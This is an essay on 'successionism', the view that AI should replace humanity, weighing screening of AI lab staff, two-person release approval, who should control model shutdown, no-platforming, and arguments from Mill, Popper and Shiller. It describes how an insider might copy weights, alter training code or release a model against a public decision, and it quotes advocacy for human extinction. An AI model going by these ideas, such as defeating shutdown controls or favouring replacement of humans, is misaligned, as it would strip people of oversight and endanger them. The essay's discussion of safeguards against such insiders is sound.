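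Friends and colleagues may reasonably keep their distance from someone whose view appals them, but an institution that wants to remove him from a post has to show that the view affects how he would do the work. The third reader's remark about Page is a better starting point for showing this than the comparison with racism.

### Safeguards and the people in charge of them

A person who wants a safeguard to fail should not be in charge of it. Keeping them out of that role doesn't require condemning them. A committed pacifist, for example, may be admirable and still be the wrong choice to command a nuclear submarine.

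Conflict-of-interest rules work in a similar way. In the United States, a federal judge who owns shares in a company must leave that company's cases to another judge. She keeps her job, and nobody has to prove that she would have been unfair. But these rules mostly concern money and family ties, which other people can check. Beliefs are harder to verify and often change.

American law on juries deals with beliefs more directly. In *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a state may not exclude people from deciding on a death sentence merely because they generally object to capital punishment. Under *Wainwright v. Witt* (1985), a judge may exclude someone whose views would "prevent or substantially impair" their performance as a juror. A juror can therefore think the death penalty is wrong and still serve, if she would follow the law. Employers could similarly ask a successionist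 whether he would operate the safeguard as instructed, even if he wished it did not exist.

Screening for work with dangerous materials goes further. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. American laboratories must now assess people's suitability before giving them access to the most dangerous pathogens, and monitor them afterwards. The Department of Energy's similar programme for certain nuclear posts includes yearly psychological evaluations and drug tests.

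These programmes screen mainly for crime, dishonesty, instability and signs of violence, and staff aren't asked which moral theory they accept. Still, if an applicant for a nuclear post had said publicly that a war that ended humanity would be acceptable, the interviewers would surely want to ask about it. Nuclear facilities also require two people to be present for the most sensitive tasks, so that someone the screening missed cannot act alone.

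### A theorist, an engineer and a person who approves releases

A theorist can publish the view in its most extreme form and still be fit for his job. In *After The Humans Are Gone*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich argued that the best thing for humans and other life on Earth would be to develop intelligent machines and then "usher in our own extinction". This is advocacy, the fourth kind of statement, but a philosopher can only persuade people, and his readers can answer him. A mathematician who studies how AI systems make decisions can also hold the view and be fit for her job, because other mathematicians can check her proofs.

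It would be different if a theorist who supports human replacement designed the tests a laboratory uses to judge whether a model is safe. A flaw in such a test could be hard to spot, and people would rely on the result. He would be in charge of part of a safeguard, and someone who did not want the safeguard to fail should at least check his work.

Theorists can also lose work over opinions that have no bearing on safety. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo says that an organisation called Resolution offered him a research post in agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act, but withdrew the offer after he had signed it. By his account, Resolution worried that his public political opinions would make it harder to hire other researchers. A new organisation may have good reason to care about recruitment, but the same reasoning would count against any unpopular opinion,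 so it would not show that a successionist was unfit for theoretical work.

An engineer who trains frontier models has more opportunities to do harm. He might be able to copy a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or change the code that trains it. In most of his work, though, a successionist and his employer both want a more capable model. Their aims are more likely to diverge when his job is to limit the model, for instance by monitoring it, securing its weights or making sure people can shut it down. Sutton has asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child. Someone who shares that objection should not be responsible for a model's shutdown controls.

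The employer could therefore leave the engineer on training and give the shutdown system to someone else. It should also require a second person to review sensitive changes, whoever makes them, because an engineer who is careless or has taken a bribe could do the same damage. If separating the duties would leave him with almost no job, the employer needs more than his opinion to judge him unfit. A statement that he would ignore an order to stop a training run would be better evidence. Druggan's remark that superintelligence was "worth the risk" does not show whether he would ignore such an order, but xAI could have asked him. A private employer may have the legal power to dismiss an engineer for his opinion anyway, but that doesn't make him unfit.

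The case for a restriction is strongest when someone decides whether to release a model. Suppose she approves a release when the expected benefit is greater than the expected loss. Let *B* be the benefit, *L* the loss if the model destroys humanity, and *p* the probability that it does. Ignoring other harms, she approves if

*p* < *B* / *L*.

A successionist might believe that AI successors would make up for a share *s* of the loss. He counts only the rest of it, so he approves if

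*p* < *B* / ((1 − *s*) × *L*).

Suppose one reviewer would refuse to release an AI model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity. A second reviewer agrees with her about everything except that he thinks AI successors would make up for a fraction *s* of the loss. If *s* is 0.9, he would accept any risk below 1 in 100. If *s* is 1, he would accept any risk. He could report every test result honestly and still approve a release that she would stop. His job is to weigh human lives against other benefits, so his opinion bears on his competence much as belief in a flat Earth bears on a geologist's.

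Money can distort the decision just as badly. An executive who counts the benefit as ten times larger because she owns shares in the company would also accept ten times the risk. If a company kept successionists out of release decisions but let large shareholders make them, it would address only one source of bias.

A company could let a successionist argue against a release but not approve one, so that his willingness to accept human extinction could not lower the standard for approval. The arrangement might even be useful with someone like Faggella, who wants to slow the AI race.

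Restrictions of this kind are hardest to impose on the people who run a company. Jacobin reports that Page has dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense". If he said this while he ran Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, no manager could have moved him to other duties, and he and his co-founder controlled most of the shareholder votes. If Lanier is right that the few people with this view are in very influential positions, some outside authority would have to restrain the company heads among them, because employers can only restrict their staff.

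### People who have not agreed to be replaced

The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström has written a Substack essay about people who welcome the end of humanity. He sets out the argument from consent in a later essay, *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026), which first appeared in a Swedish magazine. He calls it unacceptable that all eight billion people risk annihilation because a few thousand developers in Northern California will not restrain themselves.

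Häggström asks people who understand the danger to say so and to stop treating the outcome as settled. When a newspaper editor told him on a podcast that "the die is cast", he agreed that slowing AI down faced political and commercial obstacles, but objected to calling them insurmountable before anyone had tried to overcome them. He wants legislators and others to curb the race, and the magazine essay doesn't call for sanctions against individual successionists.

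Häggström's objection applies to anyone who imposes the risk, whatever they hope to gain. One of his readers told him a 1% risk of extinction would be worth taking for a 99% chance that everyone, now and in the future, could live a good life of 1,000 years. The reader would also seriously consider a 20% risk. The reader wants humans to live much longer, so this is not successionism. Häggström answered that people should at least "be asked for permission before we set the world on fire". The reader agreed that asking would be nice, but warned him not to take the result of a referendum for granted and pointed out that most decisions in history were made without a vote.

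That is a weak justification for this one. People can repeal a law or vote out a government they never chose, but nobody can reverse extinction. Even a referendum would not be enough to justify every kind of replacement. A majority might be entitled to give AI control over some public services, as long as later voters could take it back, but it could not consent to death on behalf of the people who voted no.

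AI Frontiers adds that the moral beliefs of people at AI companies are far from representative of the public's. The same may be true of bridge designers, but governments set safety standards for bridges and don't leave engineers to decide how many deaths are acceptable. Torres quotes Altman as saying that if he weren't involved in the industry, he would ask, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?"

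Replacing every successionist with someone who loves humanity would not answer Altman's question, because a few thousand people would still be deciding for everyone else. The consent argument therefore supports public control of AI more than it supports vetting employees' philosophy. It does give employers a reason to ask people in sensitive posts whether they would obey a public decision to stop. A successionist who says yes, and whose conduct gives no reason to doubt him, has met the objection as well as most of his colleagues can. One who says he would go ahead anyway has said he is prepared to do what the fifth kind of statement describes, and his employer should keep him away from powerful models whatever his reasons.

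### What a screen would catch

Questions like these help only if people answer honestly, and successionists have reasons not to. Sigal Samuel writes in *The people who want AI to replace humanity* that they know their view is taboo, and Druggan's dismissal gave them another reason to keep quiet.

Suppose that a hypothetical group of laboratories employs 1,000 researchers and screens them for the view. Fifty hold it, but 40 of them hide it because they have heard that successionists get fired. The screen also wrongly flags 19 of the other 950 (2%), perhaps because they predicted extinction or made a bad joke.

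| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the view | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Do not hold the view | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 29 | 971 | 1,000 |

The screen flags 29 people, only 10 of whom hold the view, and misses 40 others who do. If the laboratories dismissed everyone it flagged, the share of successionists among the remaining staff would fall from 5% to 4.1%. They would also lose the ten successionists open enough for a manager to talk to about their duties.

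A more careful screen would wrongly flag fewer innocent people but would still miss 40 of the other 50. If it wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the 950 innocent people, that would be about five people, and two-thirds of all flags would be correct.

A careless definition would make the results much worse. Teslo's laboratory employee expected rule by AI without preferring it. In an exchange with Häggström, Torres described the belief that digital beings will dominate the future as largely descriptive, but argued that in practice it is more or less indistinguishable from pro-extinctionism. A screen that treated expecting replacement as supporting it would flag many people who only expect it, including some who are trying to prevent it. If 10% of the 950 were wrongly flagged, the screen would falsely flag 95 people to find the same ten.

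Milder consequences might make people more honest. Suppose successionists expected a change of duties rather than dismissal, and half of the 40 who had been hiding their view stopped hiding it. With the original 2% error rate, the screen would flag 49 people, 30 of them correctly, and miss 20. But anyone who secretly planned to release an AI against the public's wishes would have the strongest reason to keep lying.

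Laboratories could protect themselves better by requiring two people to approve every release, which wouldn't involve asking anyone about their philosophical views. If they picked one approver at random from the original 1,000, there would be a 5% chance of getting a successionist. If they picked two, the chance that both were successionists would be about 1 in 400. The true chance could be higher, because people with the same opinions may seek the same posts or recommend one another. But a second approver also helps against people whom a questionnaire about human replacement would miss, such as an executive who badly needs the product to succeed.

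Some questioning may still be worthwhile for the few people who approve releases. With ten such people and the original error rate, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one would be about one in six. Each person could also have a proper interview and a chance to explain an old remark, which would be hard to offer to 1,000 people.

### Public lists of names

Some critics have started to identify supporters of human replacement. *Modern Proponents of Anti-Humanity Thought*, a page on the website Extinction Bounties, collects public statements by living people and invites readers to email more examples. It is intended as an answer to anyone who doubts that people say they want humanity to go extinct.

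The site's entry on the biologist Michael Levin quotes a paper in which he considers being supplanted, along with humanity, by "highly intelligent, motivated, creative agents" and asks what better outcome he could hope for. This is good evidence of a preference, the third kind of statement, and the site identifies the paper so readers can check the context. But the entry describes him as welcoming the eclipse of "un-augmented" humans, which leaves open whether he would want enhanced humans among the successors. The entry also criticises him for ignoring the danger of an AI with worthless goals. That may be a serious gap in his argument, but it doesn't show that he would welcome such an AI.

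A list of quotations leads to fewer false accusations than a list based on friendships or moral theories. Like the imaginary screen, it still misses people who don't speak openly. It is also a poor guide to danger unless it records what each person is in a position to do. Levin's opinion gives him no control over a frontier model, but the list would omit someone who approves releases and has never spoken publicly.

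Other people condemn individuals with less care. A commenter on *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* called Sutton, Page and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber evil, arguing that anyone who endorses "omnicide" after reflection is evil. The commenter also included Altman, although he has said he prefers merging with machines. The commenter was more cautious about an unknown rising researcher at an AI laboratory, who might or might not be evil despite doing something evil. The distinction between doing evil and being evil is sensible, but applying it to famous people requires evidence too.

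A list of pro-extinctionists based on a broad definition could include people who warn against human extinction. Torres counts Eliezer Yudkowsky as a pro-extinctionist, partly because he once asked whether humans were "kind of too sad in some ways". Yudkowsky is best known for warning that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. If a safety team screened staff using a list that included both Yudkowsky and Sutton, it could turn away one of the people most worried about human extinction.

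People who compile lists cannot control what readers do with them either. Extinction Bounties says its proposals for penalties are not an invitation to "private policing", but a disclaimer is unlikely to deter strangers who threaten people. Compilers can at least quote each person in context, ask whether the quotation represents their view, publish the reply and correct mistakes. They can also leave out junior staff, since a few clear quotations from prominent people are enough to show that the view exists.

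## Whether free inquiry requires tolerating the view

An employer can keep a successionist away from a model's shutdown controls without stopping him from arguing for his view. Refusing him a platform or firing him for his opinion makes it harder for others to hear his argument, which may be a loss to them even if he is wrong.

### Mill's three grounds

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known account of what a community loses when it silences an opinion. His second chapter offers three main grounds for letting people voice unpopular opinions. The opinion may be true, it may be partly true, or, if it is false, arguing with it may keep others from holding the truth as an empty dogma.

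Mill warns that a suppressed opinion may be true, and that even wise and decent people have suppressed ideas they should have heard. His examples include the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who persecuted Christians because he believed their religion would make society fall apart. People who would silence Sutton also believe they are protecting society, and they may be just as sure of it.

Critics of succession can answer that Rome was able to reverse its policy on Christians, whereas nobody could reverse human extinction. Mill considers a related reply, that some beliefs are so useful that society should protect them whether or not they are true. He answers that people can also be wrong about which beliefs are useful. The critics would have to show that letting Sutton speak makes extinction more likely, which others could reasonably dispute.

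Mill also separates acting on a belief from forbidding anyone to challenge it. People may act confidently on a belief if everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has done so. A government could therefore ban the release of an AI that might replace humanity and still let Sutton argue that the ban is a mistake.

Successionism may also be partly true. Its supporters may be right, for instance, that a being does not matter less merely because of its species, and still be wrong to favour replacement. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues that making robots with some human qualities could give people's lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after they die. His argument does not require humans to die out. If researchers learn that they can lose a job for talking about AI successors, they may avoid ideas like his as well as Druggan's.

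Mill's point about dogma applies especially to people who work on AI safety, because they rarely have to explain why human extinction would be bad. One of them might say that people have a right not to be killed, and another that humans are the only beings we know to be capable of complex thought and feeling. Both would sign the same statement against extinction, but the second might change sides if researchers proved that AIs were conscious. Arguing with a successionist would reveal this difference while there was still time to discuss it.

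Mill thought people should hear an opinion from someone who believes it. *Weighing the costs* (Peters and Nottelmann, 2021) cites an experiment that gives him some support. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had 47 people discuss in groups how much compensation an injured person should receive. One member of each group was secretly working with the researchers and argued from a script for more money than the others wanted. Some groups knew she was playing devil's advocate, while others thought she meant it. She made the same arguments either way, but people who thought she was sincere came up with more thoughts on both sides of the question. The study was small, and having more thoughts does not guarantee a better answer.

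Opponents can also get a view wrong when they present it themselves. Peters and Nottelmann report research in which people described their political opponents as more extreme than they were. Critics have made a similar mistake with Sutton, attributing Moravec's harsher phrases to him.

Punishing dissent also makes agreement less informative. *Academic Freedom, No-Platforming, and Appeals to "Disciplinary Competence"* (Sokal 2026) describes an anonymous survey of 470 American psychology professors about ten taboo claims in their field. Their average confidence in most of the claims was between 40% and 60%, and those who believed a claim were more afraid to say so openly. A question can therefore look settled in public when experts privately disagree. If AI companies fired everyone who questioned human control, policymakers could learn very little from the remaining employees' unanimous support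 for it.

These are good reasons to let successionists make their case somewhere, but they do not entitle anyone to a keynote. People can already find supporters' arguments for the view in books, podcasts and internet forums.

### When advocacy becomes incitement

Mill did not defend all speech. At the start of the third chapter of *On Liberty*, he says that people should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the authorities may punish someone who says the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The mob can act on the opinion before anyone has time to argue against it.

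Sutton's 2023 talk in Shanghai was more like the printed opinion that Mill would protect, because he did not ask anyone to do anything dangerous that day and critics had plenty of time to reply. A speaker would reach Mill's limit by urging a crowd of protesters outside a data centre to break in and free an AI.

The example of the mob fits a frontier laboratory less well. One employee with access to a model might be enough to release it, and he could decide calmly, weeks after someone persuaded him. He might also keep his plan secret, so nobody would know to argue with him. A laboratory could therefore reasonably treat a direct appeal to its staff to release a model without permission as incitement, even if nobody was angry and nothing happened immediately. This extends Mill's rule slightly but keeps his reason for it. The extended rule would not cover an employee who told colleagues that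 he hoped AI would one day inherit the Earth.

The rule should not extend to every talk that might indirectly make extinction more likely. *No Platforming* (Simpson and Srinivasan 2018) points out that economists who argue against welfare programmes may contribute to serious harm to poor people, yet few would exclude them from universities. By the same reasoning, if Sutton's talk counted as harmful because it might weaken support for safety rules, so would an ordinary speech against regulating AI.

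### Shiller's argument in *Bioethics*

The case for replacement has also appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, which *Bioethics* published in 2017, makes roughly this argument:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to create them without human failings such as ageing and cruelty.
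3. If people can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Resources are limited, and the land, energy and materials that humans use would support better lives if they went to artificial creatures.
5. Humanity could die out gradually and in relative comfort, so the cost to people already alive would be low.
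6. Therefore, once such creatures are possible, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave its resources to them.

Shiller assumes the first two premises and focuses on the third. He starts from the common belief that it is wrong to damage the climate for a modest gain. This choice also affects which people will be born, so those who suffer from the damage might never have existed without it. The objection must therefore be that people chose a future with less wellbeing when they could have chosen one with more, not that they made the sufferers worse off. If choosing the worse future is wrong, he argues, people also have a reason to make the future better than it would otherwise be.

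The fifth premise is weaker than he suggests. He says the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial descendants. But many people also want grandchildren, or want their language or religion to survive, and they would lose these things even if they were comfortable.

A more general objection comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen's 2011 essay *Rescuing Conservatism*, which was not about AI. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even if they could replace it with something more valuable. Few people, for example, would let a museum destroy a great painting to make room for a slightly better one. If Cohen is right, showing that artificial creatures would have better lives is not enough to prove that humanity should make way for them.

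Shiller does not discuss Cohen, but he allows that humans may have value he has overlooked. He also suggests that people could keep a "token number" of humans for diversity. This would save the species but lose most of what people now value in human life. But Cohen's principle is only a bias in favour of existing things, so an enormous improvement might outweigh it. Critics who think people should refuse replacement no matter how happy the successors would be need a further argument, perhaps that people have a right to continue their own communities.

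Shiller rejects forcing extinction on people who do not want it, and he does not propose suicide or barring anyone from having children. But in a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that people should also eradicate all animal life and give its resources to artificial creatures, a proposal that is harder to reconcile with consent.

He also says that readers may treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd can use the paper to work out which assumption is wrong. If a journal had refused to publish it, that would have been harder for successionism's opponents as well as its supporters.

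### Whether colleagues may punish what a journal accepts

It would be strange for a university to count Shiller's paper towards his promotion and dismiss a researcher for defending its conclusion at lunch. Tolerating the view only in journals would also be unfair, because it would give more freedom to professors, who have time to write journal articles, than to engineers, who mostly do not.

However, the journal's referees judge only whether an argument deserves readers, not whether its author should approve the release of AI models. And unlike a careful paper, which states its assumptions and answers objections, a remark at lunch may express only contempt. Jasmine Sun reported no argument from the man who told her he was worried about "the monkeys" remaining in charge. His colleagues could reasonably tell him the word was insulting, then ask what he meant. If he kept insulting them, his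 employer could discipline him for that, as it could discipline an opponent of succession who kept calling him a murderer.

Mill wrote that, for anyone who is not financially independent, losing their livelihood can deter as effectively as prison. He also thought that social intolerance seldom gets rid of an opinion and mostly makes people disguise it. Druggan was much more exposed to this kind of informal pressure than Sutton. In a later chapter, on people whose faults mainly affect themselves, Mill says that others may avoid someone they dislike but should not make a show of it.

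A colleague who finds successionism repulsive can therefore avoid a successionist's company or tell him what is wrong with his argument. Campaigning to get him dismissed is much harder to justify if the only complaint is that he agrees with a paper in *Bioethics*. At a university, the principles of academic freedom that protected Pianka would usually protect him too.

### Who can judge the speaker's competence

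Refusing someone a platform is different from punishing them, because nobody has a right to give a particular lecture. Simpson and Srinivasan argue that universities routinely exclude people because of what they say, and must do so to be of any use. Editors reject weak papers, examiners fail theses, and lecturers decide what students should read. On their account, academic freedom protects scholars' power to make these decisions without interference from politicians or donors.

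A university may therefore refuse to invite a Holocaust denier, who disregards the standards of historical research. It should not let students block a competent economist merely because most other economists reject her conclusions. Shiller is like the economist, because referees at a philosophy journal judged his argument worth publishing and a philosophy department can tell whether he defends it competently. If the department's members invited him and the university's managers cancelled the talk because his conclusion was shocking, the managers would violate the department's academic freedom.

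Simpson and Srinivasan say that other philosophers would probably dismiss a modern defence of slavery out of hand. Philosophers may one day regard defences of human extinction in the same way, and a department could then decline to invite anyone who offered one. Sokal objects that this reasoning confuses bad methods with unpopular conclusions. He compares biologists today, who don't invite creationists, with Soviet biologists under Trofim Lysenko, who didn't invite geneticists. Both groups excluded people who rejected the accepted theory, but only today's biologists reached theirs through open debate.

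Departments can also disagree about a speaker's competence. Simpson and Srinivasan leave open whether anyone else should be able to exclude a speaker whom philosophers consider competent, because forbidding this might stop other disciplines from upholding their own standards. Sokal thinks competence in one discipline should be enough, so each department could still choose its own guests but could not veto another's.

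This rule is also sensible for AI safety. An AI safety workshop exists to help prevent disasters such as human extinction, much as a medical conference exists to help sick people recover. Its organisers can leave Shiller out because his subject does not serve that purpose, without calling him incompetent. But the workshop's purpose does not prove that everyone must share it, and the organisers should not try to stop philosophers elsewhere from hearing him.

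Reviewers at a machine-learning conference are in a worse position to judge. They can tell whether a new algorithm works, and they can challenge Sutton's claim that AI designers understand what they make, but they have no special expertise in whether a universe of happy machines would make up for the loss of humanity. They have no professional standards for that question, so they cannot exclude a talk on it for failing to meet them.

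But for the same reason, conference organisers cannot tell whether the talk is good enough to include. Simpson and Srinivasan describe a university that invites a historian to speak at graduation, then learns that the historian is dubious and asks its history department whether to go ahead. Organisers could similarly ask a few moral philosophers to review the proposed talk. They should choose reviewers with different views, because a panel of only total utilitarians might be too easily impressed by a talk about succession.

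### What an invitation tells the audience

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* (2019) that an invitation is itself evidence for what the speaker says, because it suggests that people with good judgement think she is worth hearing. He calls this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable a belief or a person is. If he is right, organisers have another reason to be careful about whom they invite.

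In one example, two friends split a restaurant bill. One works out that each owes £34 and the other gets £36. They are equally good at arithmetic, so each should become less confident and check the sum again. If the sum were difficult and one of them had a doctorate in mathematics, the other should probably defer to her. Similarly, an audience that cannot assess a lecture for itself may defer to an invited expert.

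The strength of this evidence depends on who chose the speaker. Someone who stands on a soapbox in a park has chosen himself, so his presence there gives listeners no evidence in his favour. An invitation to a famous venue gives them much more. Levy argues that a critic cannot cancel this evidence by giving a better talk afterwards, because even if she refutes the speaker's claims, the organisers will still have chosen him.

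When someone posts a defence of succession on an internet forum such as LessWrong, readers know that he decided to post it, so the site gives him little extra authority. If the staff promoted the post, they would be telling readers that they thought it worth reading.

Levy's argument is strongest when organisers know that the speaker is wrong, as they would with someone who denies climate change. Few people know with similar certainty that every form of succession would be bad, and Shiller's paper passed peer review. But an invitation can mislead people even if the speaker is right. A machine-learning conference that invites Sutton may be vouching only for his work on reinforcement learning. If he then talks about the future of humanity, listeners may assume that the organisers have checked his philosophy too.

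The University of Toronto's decision to give Sutton a respondent helped the audience understand his view, but by Levy's argument it did not remove the authority that the invitation gave him. Information about why a speaker was chosen can weaken that authority. Levy's examples are unflattering, such as the speaker being the dean's cousin, but an honest note in the programme could have a similar effect. It could say that the organisers invited Sutton for his work on learning algorithms and have not reviewed his views on succession. Better still, they could ask him to speak about algorithms in the keynote and discuss succession in a separate session with philosophers on the panel.

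Excluding a speaker sends a signal as well. Peters and Nottelmann argue that it can make outsiders suspect academics of protecting their political opinions from criticism, and so trust their other conclusions less. In a reply to a reader, Levy accepts that an excluded speaker may present himself as a brave dissident, but adds that creationists have sought debates with scientists just to say they had taken part. He says the more harmful signal may differ from case to case. Nobody seems to have measured which does more harm for successionism. Organisers can at least avoid withdrawing an invitation by deciding whether to host a speaker before they send one.

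Levy makes a more modest claim in *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming*, a journal article from the same year. According to Peters and Nottelmann, he accepts that the benefits of hearing a mistaken speaker may sometimes outweigh the misleading signal. For successionism, those benefits are probably greater in a seminar, where people have time to question each premise, than in a keynote to thousands of engineers, who may have ten minutes for questions.

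### Popper's paradox of tolerance

Some critics might say that none of this applies to successionists, because a tolerant society need not tolerate people who want to end it. They could cite the philosopher Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance, from a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper argued that if a society tolerates everyone without limit, intolerant people will eventually destroy both the society and its tolerance.

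Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance supports suppressing opinions only in limited cases, though people often quote it as a reason to silence anyone with dangerous opinions. Popper thought it would be "most unwise" to suppress intolerant philosophies as long as others could answer them with arguments and public opinion could keep them in check. But he claimed the right to suppress them, by force if necessary, because their supporters might refuse to argue, forbid their followers to listen to reason, and teach them to answer arguments "by the use of their fists or pistols". He also thought the law should treat incitement to intolerance and persecution as a crime, like incitement to murder.

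Britain's National Union of Students had a similar threat in mind in the 1970s, when it adopted a policy of denying a platform to the National Front, a fascist party. Simpson and Srinivasan say that one might have defended this policy as an exception for groups that openly aimed to abolish liberal institutions. A critic could reply that replacing humanity would abolish those institutions too, along with everyone who relies on them. That would make succession a terrible outcome, but Popper's test also depends on how supporters of succession treat people who disagree.

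Most successionists who have spoken publicly are willing to argue with their critics. Sutton answered Patel's objections at length and said that change should be voluntary. Faggella put Brad Carson, who rejected his whole idea, on the programme in New York. Shiller answered three objections in print and ruled out force. Popper would have relied on argument and public opinion to counter all three. The strangers who threatened Pianka and his student came much closer to what Popper feared.

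A researcher who planned to release an AI in defiance of a public vote would meet Popper's description even if he had first defended his view in a journal. He would have given up trying to persuade people and decided to impose replacement on them, and his colleagues would be justified in stopping him before he acted.
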